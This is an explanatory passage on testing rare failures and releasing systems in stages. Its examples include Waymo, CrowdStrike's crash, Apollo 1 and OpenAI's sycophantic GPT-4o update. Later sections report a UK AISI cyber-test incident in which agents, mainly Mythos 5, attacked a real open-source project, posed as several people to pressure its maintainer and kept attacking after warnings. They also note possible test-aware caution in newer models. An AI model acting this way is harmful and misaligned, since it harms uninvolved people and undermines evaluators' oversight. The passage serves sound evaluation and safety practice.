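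The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, or roughly 1 − e^(−np), gives the chance that a test of n conversations will reveal a fault that occurs at a known rate p. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of a million, because np is 0.1. The developer would need 30 million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries would have a one in 10,000 chance of revealing this fault.

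Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. If the test conversations are easier than real ones, or the developer changes the model afterwards, the true rate can be well above 3/n.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer trials

Plain sampling cannot feasibly measure rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). A researcher can instead split a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a one-in-a-million answer requires passing six stages, and a tenth of the runs that reach each stage pass it, the researcher can estimate each fraction from perhaps a thousand runs and multiply the six fractions together. The runs for each stage start from those that passed the one before.

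Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They have the model begin many answers, stop at intervals to judge from its internal state which partial answers look most likely to end in the failure, and spend more of their sampling on those. Methods of this kind divide a partial answer's weight among its copies, so that five copies count for a fifth each and the copying does not bias the estimate. On safety-related tasks, the team's estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling.

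*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* instead extrapolates from the worst queries in a small set. For each of 1,000 queries, the researchers estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer. They measure how much that probability grows from the worst 1 per cent of queries to the worst 0.1 per cent, then extend the trend to the worst 0.001 per cent, which is about the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries. The forecasts can be sensitive to which queries are in the set.

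A researcher has to define a failure before using any of these methods to study it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment, and some of those will be events nobody thought to define.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the rule of three to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people were then dying per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do not have a higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone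 could not establish safety before the public began to use the cars.

A single death makes the task much harder, because the 3 in the rule then becomes 4.7.

| Deaths during the test | Limit on the rate, with 95% confidence | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

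Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now covered a similar distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The two mileages are nearly the same, but Kalra and Paddock's figure requires that there be no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate includes deaths in crashes where a driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count them on both sides. At the average human rate, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles. Chance can easily turn three into one or five, so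 even a car twice as safe would be hard to tell apart from an average human driver.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure about 200 people in 270 million miles, and chance would typically move that total by only about 14. A fall of 82 per cent is far too large to be luck. Deaths may not have fallen as much, because many fatal crashes happen at higher speeds than most city driving. Waymo did the analysis itself, and it changed its software many times during those miles, so no single version has driven all 270 million.

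Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers. It could do so responsibly only because it began with a small service and expanded it as the results came in.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Software companies do much the same with new versions. In a staged release, engineers give the new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, watch for trouble, and then widen the group to 10 per cent and eventually to everyone. They often call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. If something goes wrong, they switch users back to the old version, which is called a rollback.

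Engineers can also run the new version alongside the old one. Both receive the same live requests, but users see only the old version's answers, and the engineers compare the two. Epic's sepsis model was tested this way at Mass General Brigham. Such a hidden run cannot harm users, but engineers do not learn how users would have responded to the new answers. Hidden runs are even more limited for AI agents, because engineers cannot let two agents carry out the same task on the same files.

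Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and sends 1 per cent of them to a new version. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 will appear about 100 times on the first day, compared with 10,000 times if the company had released the version to everyone. A fault that affects one conversation in 10 million will take about 100 days to appear once. Staged release therefore protects well against common faults but not against the rarest, which engineers can find only by monitoring the full service.

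Some faults also take time to appear. The Claude Code bug that occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour would have been easy to miss in a short first stage. The first users may also differ from later ones, especially if they are the company's own staff or volunteers.

Staff can still be a useful first group of users for AI agents. Anthropic added a 24-hour review before it allowed wider internal use of agents built on Mythos Preview, a model it launched in April 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour still emerged only later, in monitored internal use, because long tasks on a network are hard to test in a short time. It argues that developers should rely less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions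 about whether to continue.

Rollback also has limits. Restoring the old version of an agent does not restore the files the new version deleted, and if an update stops a computer from starting, that computer cannot receive a fix.

### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost their systems, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

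CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the company's Falcon program, which looks for signs of attack on a customer's computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. The new detector's definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the code that collected them supplied only 20.

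CrowdStrike controlled the detector by sending out small data files, each with a rule for each of the 21 fields. A rule could be a specific value or a wildcard, which matches anything and so doesn't require the detector to read the field. Engineers used a wildcard for the 21st field in their tests and in the first several files they released, so for months the detector never tried to read the 21st value, which was missing.

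One of the rules released on 19 July had a specific value in the 21st field. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and treated whatever lay beyond the end as a memory address. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

The generic test that hid the miswiring on Intelsat 603's rocket had the same weakness. A catch-all setting is convenient because it lets a test pass under many conditions, but this also means it can hide a fault that a specific setting would expose. CrowdStrike also had a program that checked each data file before release, but its programmers had wrongly assumed that the detector received 21 values, so it approved the file.

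The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but many that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to start them one at a time in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the data files to everyone at once, because they counter new attacks and customers are exposed until they arrive. Like the shuttle managers who called a pinned tube a "standard repair", CrowdStrike had decided how carefully to introduce a change by its category. The update crashed nearly every computer that used it. If the company had begun with even 1 per cent of the machines, about 85,000 would have failed and engineers would have known within minutes. Waiting an hour before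 sending the update to the rest would have reduced customers' protection only slightly.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, and its software now checks that number when engineers build the program and again when it reads the list. The company added tests that put a specific value in each field. It also promised to release data files in stages, beginning with a canary group, and to give customers more control over when they receive them. It hired two outside firms to review its code and testing.

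### OpenAI's sycophantic model

The CrowdStrike fault stayed hidden until a particular value arrived. OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had a common fault that users could recognise when it appeared. Within days they were posting replies in which the model flattered them and approved of plainly bad ideas, including one user's decision to stop taking medication. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

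In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, and OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It thinks this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also included other changes, each of which looked beneficial when tested alone.

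The standard evaluations before release looked good. OpenAI also ran a small trial that gave some users the new version and others the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers, after talking with the model, said that something about it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement of it to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

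A longer trial with more users would probably not have changed the result, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often enjoy agreement in the conversation where they receive it. OpenAI had also used approval to train the model, so the trial repeated the error instead of revealing it. Perkin-Elmer had made the same mistake with Hubble's mirror.

Members of the public compared replies, noticed a pattern and named it, which the trial could not do. OpenAI learned from this what it should have been measuring. It changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began a rollback the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours, but it could not withdraw advice that people had already followed.

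OpenAI said that from then on a problem with a model's behaviour could block a release even if the measurements looked good. It would add sycophancy to its release evaluations, give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model by hand, and invite some users to test new versions early. It also said it would announce even small updates, because it had not expected this one to be noticeable and had said little about it.

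A few testers' sense that a model feels wrong is weak evidence, and a company that stopped a release for every such remark would release very little. But it is a good reason to look for the cause, and in this case the search might have taken a few days.

### A rehearsal that killed its crew

More realistic tests can help reveal faults that appear only in real conditions, but they can also reproduce the dangers of real use. Three astronauts died in a rehearsal on the ground. Ten months later, NASA launched the first complete Saturn V, with all its stages live, without a crew.

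On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in their capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket, practising the countdown for the mission now called Apollo 1. This "plugs-out" test copied several launch conditions. The spacecraft was to run on its own power, the crew wore their spacesuits, technicians sealed the hatch, and the cabin held pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire started and burst the cabin about 15 seconds after the crew first reported it. Workers on the pad needed about five minutes to get the hatches open.

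The *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967) found that NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because there was no fuel in the rocket. The board called the conditions extremely hazardous. Materials that burn slowly in air burn fiercely in pure oxygen, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon and other combustible material near vulnerable wiring. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and even without a fire the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. Fire, rescue and medical teams were not standing by. The board could not identify the exact source of the fire but thought it was most probably an electrical arc.

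NASA had filled its cabins with pure oxygen on the pad throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes. None of the 16 crewed launches had a cabin fire, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fire rate as high as about one in six launches. Ground tests added to this record, but it could not show that the practice was safe in a new, larger capsule with different materials.

A rehearsal in ordinary air would have been less faithful and would have been recorded as a test exception, but it would probably have served just as well, since the main purpose was to check power and procedures. The fire hazard would still have been there on launch day, when the crew would have been in the same sealed cabin with a fuelled rocket underneath. Engineers needed to test the cabin for fire without people inside, and they did so afterwards by setting fires in a full-size copy. NASA also fitted a hatch that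 opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and added nitrogen to the cabin's oxygen on the pad.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a less damaging accident in July 2026. To test how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, it had seven models try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the task 122 times across two such networks. The agents had access to the real internet because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have it. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

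UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected with the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by the intended route, then decided that a public software project was part of the exercise. It tried to get harmful code accepted into the project and posed as several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

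Part of the cause was that the instructions in some runs wrongly ruled out the intended solution, leaving the agent no permitted way to succeed. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It admitted that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The clean record came from weaker models, much as Ariane 4's came from a slower rocket than Ariane 5.

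Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. It mistook real people for part of a test and behaved worse, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

### What replays of the incident showed

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation. Both organizations restarted the model from points in the original record, changed the information it had, and observed what it did next.

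Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. When researchers edited the model's notes from before the attack to say that it could harm real people, Mythos 5's rate fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when it had explicit evidence that the developers were real. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives these figures and Anthropic's name for the effect, "momentum". The model's own progress notes led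 it to treat its plan as already approved.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays, in which a simulator with no internet access wrote the tools' responses. Long tasks exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the scaffold has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

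When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be between about 3 and 31 per cent.

Anthropic's warnings worked far better than AISI's, probably in large part because of their timing. Anthropic's figure of 13 per cent comes from warnings given before the attack began, while AISI restarted the model when it was already well into its plan. The replays also show that a model's answer to a direct question can be a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task. Six of the seven models in AISI's replays frequently continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would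 harm real people.

AISI then built a larger test, with 100 similar simulated scenarios, to see how common the behaviour was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the share in which it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Wrote that its tool results were fabricated |
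|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 carried out an attack, but their reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 reasoned mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. Both results are also limited by the number of runs. The rate of 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 implies about 300 runs, and 300 runs without an attack are still consistent with a failure rate of 1 per cent.

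Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the progress since Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations may be partly true, and AISI's data cannot separate them. METR is carrying out an independent review.

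AISI recommends that evaluators take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model has written that nothing is real. Such a remark would normally be a reason to discount the behaviour, but it has been a weaker one since July, when Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about a real person.

### Making realistic tests safer

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made three changes and was able to resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It has tightened control over what agents can reach on the internet, monitors runs as they happen, and has reviewed how it designs its tests. Internet access is no longer the default in its cyber tests, and staff must justify it each time. AISI also planned extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In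 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Attempts to cut off a test's internet access can fail. Anthropic has reported other cyber tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected it. Those agents had better reason than Mythos 5 did to think that nothing they touched was real.

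Tighter controls also make the test less like the attack it represents, and evaluators should record that as a test exception. Simulated tools avoid the danger, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognised them, so AISI left the model out of the replays. Evaluators of the most capable models therefore face a trade-off between a realistic test that could do damage and a safe one that the model may recognise as simulated. One compromise is to allow only the few real connections that the task needs and have someone watch them.

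American agencies recommend much the same. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should let an agent reach only approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor, and should test these controls before relying on them. They should decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when monitoring fails. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanism all work.
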